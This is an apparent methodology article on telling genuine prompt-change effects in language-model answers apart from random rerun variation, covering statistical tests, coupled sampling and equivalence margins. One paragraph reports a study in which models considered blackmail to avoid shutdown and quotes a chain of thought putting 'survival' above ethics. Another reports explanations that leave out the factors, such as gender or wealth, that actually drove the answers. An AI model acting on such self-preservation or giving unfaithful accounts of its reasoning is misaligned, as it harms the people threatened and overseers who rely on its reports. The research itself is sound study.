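If altering the premise lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the two answers differ 42% of the time and match 58% of the time. A tester with one pair of answers will more often than not conclude that the premise made no difference. Some of the differences are also misleading, because in 6% of all pairs the answer changes in the direction opposite to the effect.

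Over many such items, the tester could notice that 42% is well above the null flip rate of 18%. The excess is $(2p-1)(p-q)$, so the same shift is harder to detect when the original answer was less certain. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 24 percentage points to the flip rate, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 adds only 6. If the original answers were evenly split, the flip rate is 50% whatever the alteration does, even if it makes the model completely certain.

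An alteration that makes the usual answer more likely can push the flip rate below its null value. If that answer's probability rises from 60% to 100%, the flip rate is 40%, compared with a null value of 48%.

Yang and colleagues criticise the flip rate for missing a drop in an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85, because that answer remains the most probable. The criticism holds if the tester records only the most probable answer. If the tester samples answers instead, the drop would raise the flip rate from 9.5% to 18.5%, but any single pair of answers would still have more than an 80% chance of matching.

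Real effects can also cancel out in an average score, just as the random changes between runs of Llama-3-8B did. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the pseudo-words did not change GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one broad knowledge benchmark. But its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 points after the noise correction, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. The much newer GPT-5.5 was steadier, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth still fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark.

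Some statistical tests can also miss changes in answers that balance out. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 108 simple logic questions about geometric figures, in four versions. They point out that comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two sets of answers can each be 50% accurate and not agree on a single question. They compare the answers themselves with McNemar's test, which takes the items on which two versions differ and checks whether the differences go mostly in one direction.

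If 54 of the 108 questions went from right to wrong and the other 54 from wrong to right, McNemar's test would find no difference. Raganato and colleagues report that none of their tests came near significance and conclude that the models' behaviour is mostly invariant. But their results show only that the changes did not favour one direction, which could be true even if many answers changed.

Noise also limits how small an effect a test can detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls baseline variability *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging over repeated runs helps a lot. Wang estimates that, on a programming benchmark of 164 questions, averaging reduces the smallest detectable difference between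 typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. A counterfactual test compares one model with itself on closely matched prompts, so the gain from averaging is probably at least as large.

### What a majority of three runs does

A common precaution is to run each prompt three times and keep the majority answer. With two possible answers, the majority is the usual answer with probability $m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, and the null flip rate becomes $2m(1-m)$. At $p = 0.8$, $m$ is 0.896, and the null flip rate falls from 32% to about 19%.

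| Probability of the usual answer | One run per prompt | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 19% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting reduces false flips well on items whose answers were already fairly stable, but poorly on the less stable items that cause most of them. In the set with 20 items split 60/40, a majority of three lowers the expected number of false flips only from 9.6 to 9.1. At an even split, adding votes doesn't help, because either answer is equally likely to win the majority.

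Voting also changes what the tester measures. Wang notes that averaging preserves a model's mean score while majority voting does not. A model that is right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time after a vote of three, and one that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%.

Voting also doesn't reliably reveal a real effect. When an answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a majority of three runs before the change matches a majority of three after it 64% of the time, compared with 58% for single runs. With enough runs per vote, the majorities would match almost every time because the same answer is more likely both before and after, while a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 would almost certainly flip the majority. A majority vote therefore mainly tests whether the probability crossed one half, which may have little to do with how much the premise changed it.

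### Randomness as a rival explanation

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) raise this problem about their own results in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. They wrote a program that generates puzzles about witnesses. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and further witnesses accuse one another in turn. A model must decide whether to believe Alice, under the rule that witnesses are credible unless someone testifies that they are lying. The program made 100 versions of each chain length, from 1 to 25 witnesses, by changing the names and Alice's statement.

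At most lengths, the models (all since superseded) got some versions of a puzzle right and others wrong. Steging and colleagues suggest that particular names or statements may trigger errors, which would indicate brittle reasoning. They also offer "a different explanation", that the models are non-deterministic and might answer the same puzzle differently a second time, but they did not control for this.

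Running each version once cannot show whether the names or random variation in the model's answers caused the failures. If the names had no effect and the model had a 70% chance of solving every version of a given length, it would still get about 70 of the 100 right and 30 wrong. Repeating each version would help, because if the names matter, the model should solve some versions consistently more often than others.

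Steging and colleagues respond that a model used in law should reason correctly all the time. That's a fair standard of reliability, but a model that fails at random doesn't meet it either, so their response doesn't support the more specific suggestion that irrelevant names change the model's reasoning.

They also used single runs to decide which puzzles were hard. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview 262 puzzles that had a more complex structure of accusations and that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It solved 91.6% of them. Some of those puzzles may have been included only because a model happened to get them wrong on that run. This wouldn't produce the automatic change in accuracy described above, because o1-preview's own answers weren't used to select the puzzles, but the set may be easier than the label "hard" implies.

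### Why the reasoning text makes the error persuasive

If a model answers "yes" one time and "no" the next without explanation, a tester might suspect chance. But when each answer comes with a chain of thought, the tester can compare the two arguments, and the difference between them looks like the reason the answer changed.

Steging and colleagues make such a comparison with a puzzle in which Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Nobody contradicts Bob, so Alice should not be believed. With the witnesses in that order, GPT-4o mentioned Bob but based its conclusion on Dan's claim and answered that Alice should be believed. When the puzzle began with Dan and ended with Alice, GPT-4o noted that nobody had contradicted Bob and answered correctly. Steging and colleagues infer from the two texts that a new order can help because GPT-4o reasons from top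 to bottom and tends to treat the first claim it reads as true.

That may well be true, but the two texts are weak evidence for it. A chain of thought usually supports the answer it ends with, so two runs with different answers will tend to contain different arguments, whether or not the prompt changed. A second run of the original puzzle might also have included the observation that nobody had contradicted Bob.

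The totals are much better evidence. Over 2,540 puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 75% after shuffling, far more than independent random draws would produce, so the new order clearly affected its answers. To find out why, a researcher could sample many responses for each order and count how many overlook the uncontradicted witness.

Readers are also poor at telling which parts of a chain of thought matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people chains of thought from two open models solving simple arithmetic problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

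Part of that low score may come from how Levy and colleagues determined the right answers. They deleted one sentence at a time and regenerated the next step at temperature zero. This removes random sampling, but when two continuations are almost equally likely, a small change to the text can still switch which one the model produces. In their example, the crucial sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it may only have caused such a switch, in which case there was no logical dependency for a reader to find.

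Resampling gives a more direct check on a stated reason. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some chains of thought included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would take for the motive. Macar and colleagues resampled the text from those sentences onward and looked at continuations in which the idea did not reappear. The distribution of final actions hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. The experiment suggests that the stated drive for self-preservation had little to do with the decision, though it doesn't rule out an unstated one.

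## How can an effect of the premise be separated from rerun variation?

A tester can separate an effect of the premise from rerun variation by running both prompts repeatedly and checking whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain. The best method depends on how many items and runs the tester has. A tester who controls how the model samples tokens can also remove much of the random variation.

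### One item, many runs

Suppose the model answers "no" to the late insurance claim in all ten runs. When the tester changes 40 days to 20, the model answers "no" five times and "yes" five times. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the premise had no effect.

If changing the premise had no effect, all 20 runs would come from the same answer distribution, and the five "yes" answers would be equally likely to fall on any five runs. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs out of 20. In 252 of these, or 1.6%, all five belong to the altered prompt. In another 1.6%, all five belong to the original prompt, an equally large difference. Adding the two gives a *p-value* of about 0.03. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

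| "No" answers to the original prompt (of 10) | "No" answers to the altered prompt (of 10) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0007 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02 |

Ten runs per prompt are only enough to detect large effects. If the true probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the test will reach significance only about 15% of the time, and the tester would need around 40 runs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the probability is instead 0.8 for both prompts, the test wrongly finds a difference in fewer than 1% of cases, because so few runs allow only a few possible p-values, which makes the test conservative.

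The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that only the premise differs between the two groups. In Yang and Wang's study, for example, Fisher's test would show a significant difference between Claude Opus 5's later run and any earlier run, even though the prompts were identical.

### Many items, several runs each

With many items, a *permutation test* can combine weak evidence from all of them. Yang and colleagues ran one on 100 medical cases, with ten runs per prompt at temperature 0.7. They measured how far apart two sets of answers were by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Let $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ be the shares of runs that gave answer $k$ to the original and altered prompts, and let $M(k)$ be the average of the two. The divergence is

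$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where an answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two prompts have no answers in common. For ten "no" answers against five "no" and five "yes", $M$ is 75% "no" and 25% "yes", and the divergence is 0.31.

The test then has four steps:

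1. Calculate the divergence for each item and take the mean over all items.
2. Pool the 20 answers to each item and deal them at random into two groups of ten, as if the prompts had been interchangeable.
3. Recalculate the mean divergence from these shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times (Yang and colleagues did so 10,000 times) and count how often the shuffled mean is at least as large as the real one.

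If $c$ of $B$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real arrangement among the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

The shuffling is necessary because a divergence can't be negative, so random variation pushes its average above zero even when the premise has no effect. If a model answers "no" to both prompts 80% of the time, ten runs of each will give an average divergence of about 0.04. The test shuffles answers only within an item because different items have different answer distributions. With one item and two possible answers, the permutation test gives the same p-value as Fisher's test if there are enough shuffles.

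If all 20 answers to an item agree, its divergence is zero before and after any shuffle, since shuffling only rearranges identical answers. Adding 900 such items to a set of 100 would divide the mean divergence by ten without changing the p-value. Yang and colleagues therefore report how many cases were informative, meaning that at least one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. The number ranged from 7 to 80 out of 100, depending on the model, the question and the alteration. A test with seven informative cases shows little about the other 93 except that their answers never varied.

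Combining items adds a lot of power. If the probability of "no" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 on each of 100 items, Fisher's test with ten runs per prompt would detect only about 15 of the changes individually, but the permutation test would leave almost no doubt that something had changed. Because the divergence ignores direction, the permutation test also detects shifts that would cancel out in an average score, but a significant result doesn't show which items changed or in which direction. It also doesn't show that the meaning of the premise caused the change, since a rewording might have had the same effect.

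For one-token answers, the tester can calculate the divergence directly from the token probabilities. In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that divergences calculated this way detected moderate effects well, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms.

### Only one run per prompt

A tester who has run each prompt only once can't use either of these methods, but *McNemar's test* can still detect a shift across many items. If the premise has no effect and the model answers "yes" to an item with probability $p$ and "no" with probability $1-p$, a flip from "no" to "yes" has probability $p(1-p)$, and so does a flip from "yes" to "no". Rerun variation therefore produces about the same number of flips in each direction, however unstable the answers are.

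The test checks whether the flips are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. Suppose 25 of 100 items flip, 20 from "no" to "yes" and 5 from "yes" to "no". Coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only 0.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.004. If the split were 13 to 12, the p-value would be 1. In the 20-to-5 case, 15 more items flip to "yes" than to "no", so the estimated average effect is a rise of 15 percentage points in the probability of "yes".

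In a counterfactual test, the tester usually knows which way each answer should change, and should count flips by whether they match that prediction. For example, an insurance test might change late claims to timely ones in half its items and timely claims to late ones in the other half. A model that used the filing date would produce equal numbers of flips from "no" to "yes" and from "yes" to "no", so McNemar's test would miss the effect. Comparing the number of flips towards the predicted answer with the number away from it would reveal it.

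The test can't measure how stable the answers are, because equal numbers of flips in each direction cancel out. Raganato and colleagues used it for that purpose, even though they had run every model three times with different random seeds. They could have compared how often an answer changed between versions with how often it changed between seeds, which would have shown directly whether the rewording mattered.

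### Estimating the effect on each item

A significance test doesn't give the size of the effect on a particular item, and an estimate from a few runs is very noisy. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by pooling information across items. It examines whether a model's explanations mention the parts of the question that actually influenced its answers.

In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the candidates' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. The younger candidate's share fell from 74% to 30%, far too large a change to be rerun variation. None of the model's explanations mentioned gender.

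For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues used a second model to identify the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and to write versions with one concept removed or changed. They sampled 50 responses to every version. They measured a concept's effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the answer distribution after the edit from the distribution before it. This has the same form as one of the two sums in the Jensen-Shannon formula, but with the original distribution in place of $M$. If calculated from raw shares, the divergence would be infinite whenever an answer appeared only after the edit.

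Instead, they estimate the answer distributions with a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, a set of regressions that share information. They assume that concepts of the same category, such as the social identities of the people in a question, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model estimates the typical effect size in each category from the data and uses it to moderate the estimate for each item.

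A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let the real effects in a category vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$, and let $s$ be the standard error of the change observed on one item. The moderated estimate is

$$\text{observed change} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 percentage points and the observed share of "no" answers to one item falls by 30 points. With ten runs per prompt and an answer probability near 0.8, $s$ is about 18 points and the estimated fall is 7 points. With 50 runs per prompt, $s$ is 8 points and the estimated fall is 18 points.

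Matton and colleagues then score faithfulness as the correlation between the concepts' estimated effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means the explanations cite the most influential concepts most often. They estimate this score with a second hierarchical model because most questions contain only a few concepts. They tested three language models, all since superseded, on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

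| Model | Faithfulness, social bias (90% credible interval) | Faithfulness, medical exams (90% credible interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

A 90% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right. Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's explanations of its answers on social bias are more faithful than those of the two more advanced models. The models' intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be due to chance, although GPT-3.5 also ranked first on the medical questions.

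One question used by Matton and colleagues describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64, against 0.03 for each of the other two concepts), but its explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing and never their wealth. When the question mentioned wealth, GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. Without that information, it often chose the man who was asking for help, though the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid such judgements when a question mentions a social identity, and that its explanations do not reveal this.

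If one item really does behave differently from the rest of its category, pooling pulls the estimate for that item towards what is typical. The method also doesn't control for rewording, so any effect of the second model's changes to the phrasing is included in the concept's estimated effect. Mixed models, which are related to hierarchical models but need not be Bayesian, also separate differences between items from variation between runs, and researchers have used them to reanalyse the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic.

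### Reusing the same random numbers

These methods all average over the random draws. *Coupled sampling* instead uses the same random numbers for both prompts, so different draws can't explain different answers. Identical prompts then produce identical outputs, apart from any rounding differences in the hardware.

This requires a rule for turning random numbers into tokens. The usual choice is the *Gumbel-max* construction, which gives every token $i$ a score

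$$\log p_i + U_i, \qquad U_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability and $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The model outputs the token with the highest score. This transformation of $u_i$ produces what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and it ensures that each token wins with exactly its own probability. Coupled sampling keeps the $U_i$ and changes only the probabilities.

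Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give an example with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 after a change. A is selected when the difference between two random numbers, $U_A - U_B$, is greater than $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or −0.41, before the change and −0.85 after it. If the same random numbers are reused, any that selected A before will select it again. The output changes only from B to A, when $U_A - U_B$ lies between −0.85 and −0.41, which happens 10% of the time. With independent draws, the outputs would differ 46% of the time, and in 18% of all pairs the change would be from A to B, opposite to the effect.

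Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. When two models answer the same prompt and only two tokens are possible, their coupled outputs differ with a probability equal to the difference between the models' probabilities for a given token, and always in the same direction. The mathematics is the same for one model on two prompts. If the insurance answer were a single token and the premise lowered the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.6, coupled runs would differ 30% of the time, always changing from "no" to the other answer, while independent runs would differ 42% of the time. If the premise left the probability unchanged, coupled runs would never differ.

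Coupling also reduces the number of runs a tester needs, especially when the answer distributions are close. The reduction is about 36% for the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and about 86% for a fall from 0.8 to 0.75. In experiments with small open models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two Llama models on computer science questions, and up to 75% fewer when the models were very similar. When the models were very different, coupling had almost no effect.

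Most of those experiments required only a letter or a number as the answer. Coupling would be more useful when the answer follows a long chain of thought, because token probabilities can't replace sampling there, but it also tends to fail in those cases.

Reusing the original run's random numbers after changing the premise can separate the premise's effect from rerun variation. Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story they had generated with a small Llama model, about a Captain Lyra who searches for a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, it matched word for word through the next sentence and into the one after before diverging. Lyra's treasure vanishes and she ends up alone, while Maeve is reunited with her lost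 love.

The new name changed the probabilities slightly, which was eventually enough to change one token. From then on, the model was continuing a different text, so its probabilities could differ much more. The random numbers also stop lining up with the content, because each one is tied to a position in the output. If one chain of thought contains an extra word, the number that helped choose "however" in one run may help choose a comma in the other. In the worst case, the final answers are no more alike than those of two independent runs.

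This limits what a coupled test can show. Changing an irrelevant detail of the insurance claim, such as the policyholder's name, could also change the chain of thought and flip the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore see coupling as a complement to a paraphrase baseline, since coupling controls the randomness of the output and the baseline controls for the wording of the input.

Coupling can still reveal effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had the same Llama model invent census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same random numbers. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. The sample is small, and they did not measure how much an irrelevant change would have moved the incomes.

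*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to text that a model has already written. Nobody recorded the random numbers used to generate that text, but the chosen tokens limit what they could have been. In the two-token example, an output of A means that $U_A - U_B$ was greater than −0.41, so the tester can draw new numbers that satisfy this condition. If the altered prompt lowered A's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the output would still be A in half of the draws. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to study edits to the models themselves, and found that changes aimed at one trait, such as gender, also altered unrelated text.

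Half is more than the 30% chance that A would have in an independent run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this method always makes the observed token more likely to appear again. The size of this increase can depend on the sampling rule. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that different rules can give the same token probabilities but imply different outputs for a particular run under other conditions. They justify the Gumbel rule mainly by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice. The choice of rule doesn't affect the average change in an answer's probability, but it does affect whether a particular run would have produced "yes".

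Few testers can use coupling on the largest models because it requires the probability of every candidate token at each step, and usually control of the sampler. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that providers could use coupling in their internal evaluations or share the probabilities with benchmarking platforms. The results of Atil and colleagues show that a fixed random seed on a hosted service is not a reliable substitute.

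### Many tests, and large effects

Testers often run many tests, such as one for every item, model or type of alteration. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, including any that the tester ran but did not report. Yang and colleagues used it when they repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with the old model GPT-2 Large. Of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, 13 had a p-value below 0.05, but only 5 had one below the corrected threshold of 0.0018. Chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05, so some of the eight that missed the corrected threshold were probably not false alarms.

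With few runs per item, the correction can make Fisher's test almost useless. For 100 items, the threshold is 0.0005. If the original prompt gets ten "no" answers in ten runs, the altered prompt must get at most one in ten, because two would give a p-value of 0.0007. A single permutation test on the whole set avoids this problem if the tester only needs to know whether the premise affected any item. To find out which items changed, the tester can use the less strict *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the items reported as changed.

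In a large enough sample, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They compared the effect of swapping the person's gender with the effect of paraphrasing the biography. The swap had the larger effect, with a p-value below one in a million, but the share of answers it flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the logit of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. That would turn an even split into 38% for "professor" and 62% for "nurse", but the gap between the two logits was usually too wide for the shift to change the answer (its standard deviation was 15 to 20).

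Testers should therefore report the estimated size of a shift and its uncertainty. When the "no" answers to the insurance claim fall from ten in ten to five in ten, the estimated drop is 50 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 76 points, so the premise may have had a modest effect or a very large one.

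## Which verdicts are indeterminate?

When the p-value is above 0.05, the runs are compatible with the premise having no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large effect. Ten runs per prompt are usually too few to detect even a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of "no", so a tester who recorded every non-significant result as "unchanged" would often be wrong. With three runs per prompt, that tester would record "unchanged" every time, because even three "no" answers against three "yes" answers give a p-value of 0.1 in Fisher's test.

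Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect, as Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests*. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds this error behind claims that a model shrunk to save memory is "near-lossless". McNemar's test checks for evidence of a difference, which a small enough evaluation will never produce. Yang and colleagues, who used small medical datasets, caution that their null results show only that they could not distinguish the effect from their baseline.

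### Three possible verdicts

A tester can avoid the error by allowing a third verdict. The rule below uses the confidence interval for the shift in an answer's probability, which is the range of shifts that are plausible given the runs. It also uses an *equivalence margin*, the largest shift that the tester decides in advance to treat as no change.

- The item is *changed* if the 95% interval excludes zero.
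- It is *unchanged* if the 90% interval lies wholly within the margin, for example between −10 and +10 points.
- Otherwise the verdict is *indeterminate*.

The second condition combines two tests, one to rule out a fall as large as the margin and one to rule out a rise that large. Each test leaves out 5% at one end, which gives a 90% interval. The true shift can't be both a fall and a rise, so the risk of wrongly calling an item unchanged stays at 5%. Lakens explains this procedure, called *two one-sided tests*.

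The rule draws on standard equivalence testing but is not established practice in counterfactual tests. Two recent studies use similar rules. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) manipulates what AI agents encounter and applies almost the same criteria to each manipulation, with a 5-point margin fixed before its main runs. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) classifies comparisons between models as different, equivalent or inconclusive. Both studies judge averages over many cases, but a counterfactual test may need a verdict on a single item.

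For one item, let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the shares of "no" answers to the original and altered prompts, with $N$ runs of each. The interval for the fall is approximately

$$(\hat p - \hat q) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\hat q(1-\hat q)}{N}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% one. The formula breaks down when a share is close to 0% or 100%, so the first and third rows of this table use methods designed for such cases. All three items had 20 runs per prompt, and the margin is 10 points. A fall in "no" counts as positive.

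| "No" answers, original then altered | Fall in points | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, then 1 | 95 | 70 to 99 | 76 to 99 | changed |
| 12, then 9 | 15 | −16 to +46 | −11 to +41 | indeterminate |
| 20, then 20 | 0 | −17 to +17 | −14 to +14 | indeterminate |

A tester might read the second item as a modest effect or as noise, depending on what they expected. The runs are compatible with a rise of 16 points, no shift, or a fall of 46 points.

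The third item is indeterminate even though all its answers agree. Twenty identical answers are compatible with a model that answers differently up to 14% of the time, so the probability of "no" may have fallen from 100% to 86%. The verdict becomes "unchanged" at 29 runs per prompt if all the answers still agree. A true shift of 10 points or more would require at least one of the prompts to get a different answer at least 10% of the time, and 29 runs of that prompt would then all agree less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29} = 0.047$).

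### When a shift is real but smaller than the margin

With enough runs, an item can meet both of the first two conditions. Suppose the model answers "no" in 1,600 of 2,000 runs of the original prompt and 1,520 of 2,000 runs of the altered one. The rate of "no" answers falls by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7. The interval excludes zero and lies within a margin of 10 points.

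If the probability changed, but by less than the margin, the tester should report both facts along with the interval. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, did this for four models whose accuracy differed detectably between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points against a margin of 10. It calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A single label would leave out one of the two facts, depending on which check came first. Piccolo and colleagues check for equivalence first, so they would label such a case equivalent, while a tester who checked for a difference first would label it changed.

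Which fact matters more depends on the question. If the premise is the policyholder's ethnicity, a reliable shift of even 4 points may be unacceptable, and the tester should have chosen a smaller margin. If the premise is the filing date, which should reverse the answer, a shift of 4 points means that the date barely affected the model's answers.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how large a shift must be to matter. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model follows the 30-day deadline could accept a margin of 10 percentage points, because following it should move the probability by nearly 100. An insurer that decides 10,000 claims a year might need a smaller one, since a 10-point shift could alter about 1,000 decisions.

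*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses similar reasoning to set a margin of 5 points for comparing eight models with close scores, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Both also report results for other margins, which is useful because the verdict can depend on the margin. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks whether evaluations that stop early give the same scores as full ones. Three of its nine comparisons were undecided, but two of those used a margin of 2 points and counted as equivalent at 5 points.

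That dependence is also the reason to fix the margin before seeing the interval. Otherwise, a tester can always choose a margin wide enough to contain the interval.

A tester who cannot justify a particular margin can instead report the smallest margin that would have given an "unchanged" verdict. That margin is 41 points for the item with 12 and then 9 "no" answers, and 14 points for the item with 20 and then 20. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its null results this way. With over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been significant, so a test against zero would have told readers little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) adds that such a figure only bounds the effect and does not establish equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so it treats that result as "inconclusive rather than null".

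### What baseline variability allows a tester to decide

The width of the interval depends on how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. With 100 runs per prompt, the 95% interval is about ±14 points if the model is evenly split, and about ±6 points if it gives its usual answer 95% of the time.

The number of runs per prompt needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p$ to $q$ is roughly

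$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}$$

An "unchanged" verdict has its own requirement. If there is truly no shift, the number of runs per prompt needed for an 80% chance of showing this within a margin $m$ is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{8.56 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The term $2p(1-p)$ is the null flip rate, so an item that flips five times as often when unaltered needs five times as many runs.

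| Probability of the usual answer | 95% interval with 100 runs per prompt | Runs per prompt to detect a 10-point fall | Runs per prompt to show no change within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | ±6 points | about 140 | about 80 |
| 0.8 | ±11 points | about 290 | about 270 |
| 0.5 | ±14 points | about 385 | about 430 |

Halving the fall or the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Showing that an evenly split item changes by no more than 5 percentage points would take about 1,700 runs of each prompt.

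A test can therefore have too small a sample to show equivalence. With 100 runs per prompt and an even split of answers, the 90% interval for the difference between prompts is about ±12 points, so it can't fit within a margin of ±10 even if both prompts get the same number of "no" answers. Piccolo and colleagues describe this problem in their own study. They asked whether models that had seen no labelled examples could label emotions in social media posts as well as models trained for the task, and allowed a margin of 2 points in the accuracy score. For the main comparison, the estimated difference was 0.9 points, with a 90% interval from 4.0 points worse to 0.7 points better. The intervals for this type of comparison were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide, too wide to fit within the 4-point range that the margin allowed. Even if the true difference were zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would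 have required test sets four to seven times larger.

Reaching a separate verdict on each unstable item takes many runs. For 100 evenly split items, 385 runs per prompt come to 77,000 runs across the two prompts. Estimating the items' mean shift takes far fewer, since ten runs per prompt (2,000 in total) would estimate it to within about 4 points. That might justify calling the set unchanged on average, but almost every individual verdict would remain indeterminate.

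### How large the undecided category is

Few studies report how many of their cases were indeterminate. The 2026 studies that do are not counterfactual tests of single items, so their figures are only a rough guide to what a tester should expect.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a model judge which of two answers was better under eight sets of instructions, and classified 500 prompts by how consistently the model favoured the same answer. The verdict was unanimous for 26.4% of prompts, had a clear majority for 27.2%, and was "unresolved" for 46.4%. The unresolved share ranged from 33.6% to 54.4% when the paper varied its thresholds, so the paper does not treat these groups as natural divisions. Because the instructions differed between conditions, the unresolved share includes more than baseline variability.

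*Would this change your answer?* is closer to a counterfactual test, and it also leaves intermediate results unlabelled. It tests claims that editing a prompt changes how often some behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, sampling 30 responses to each prompt before and after the edit. It counts a claim as true if the observed rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15.

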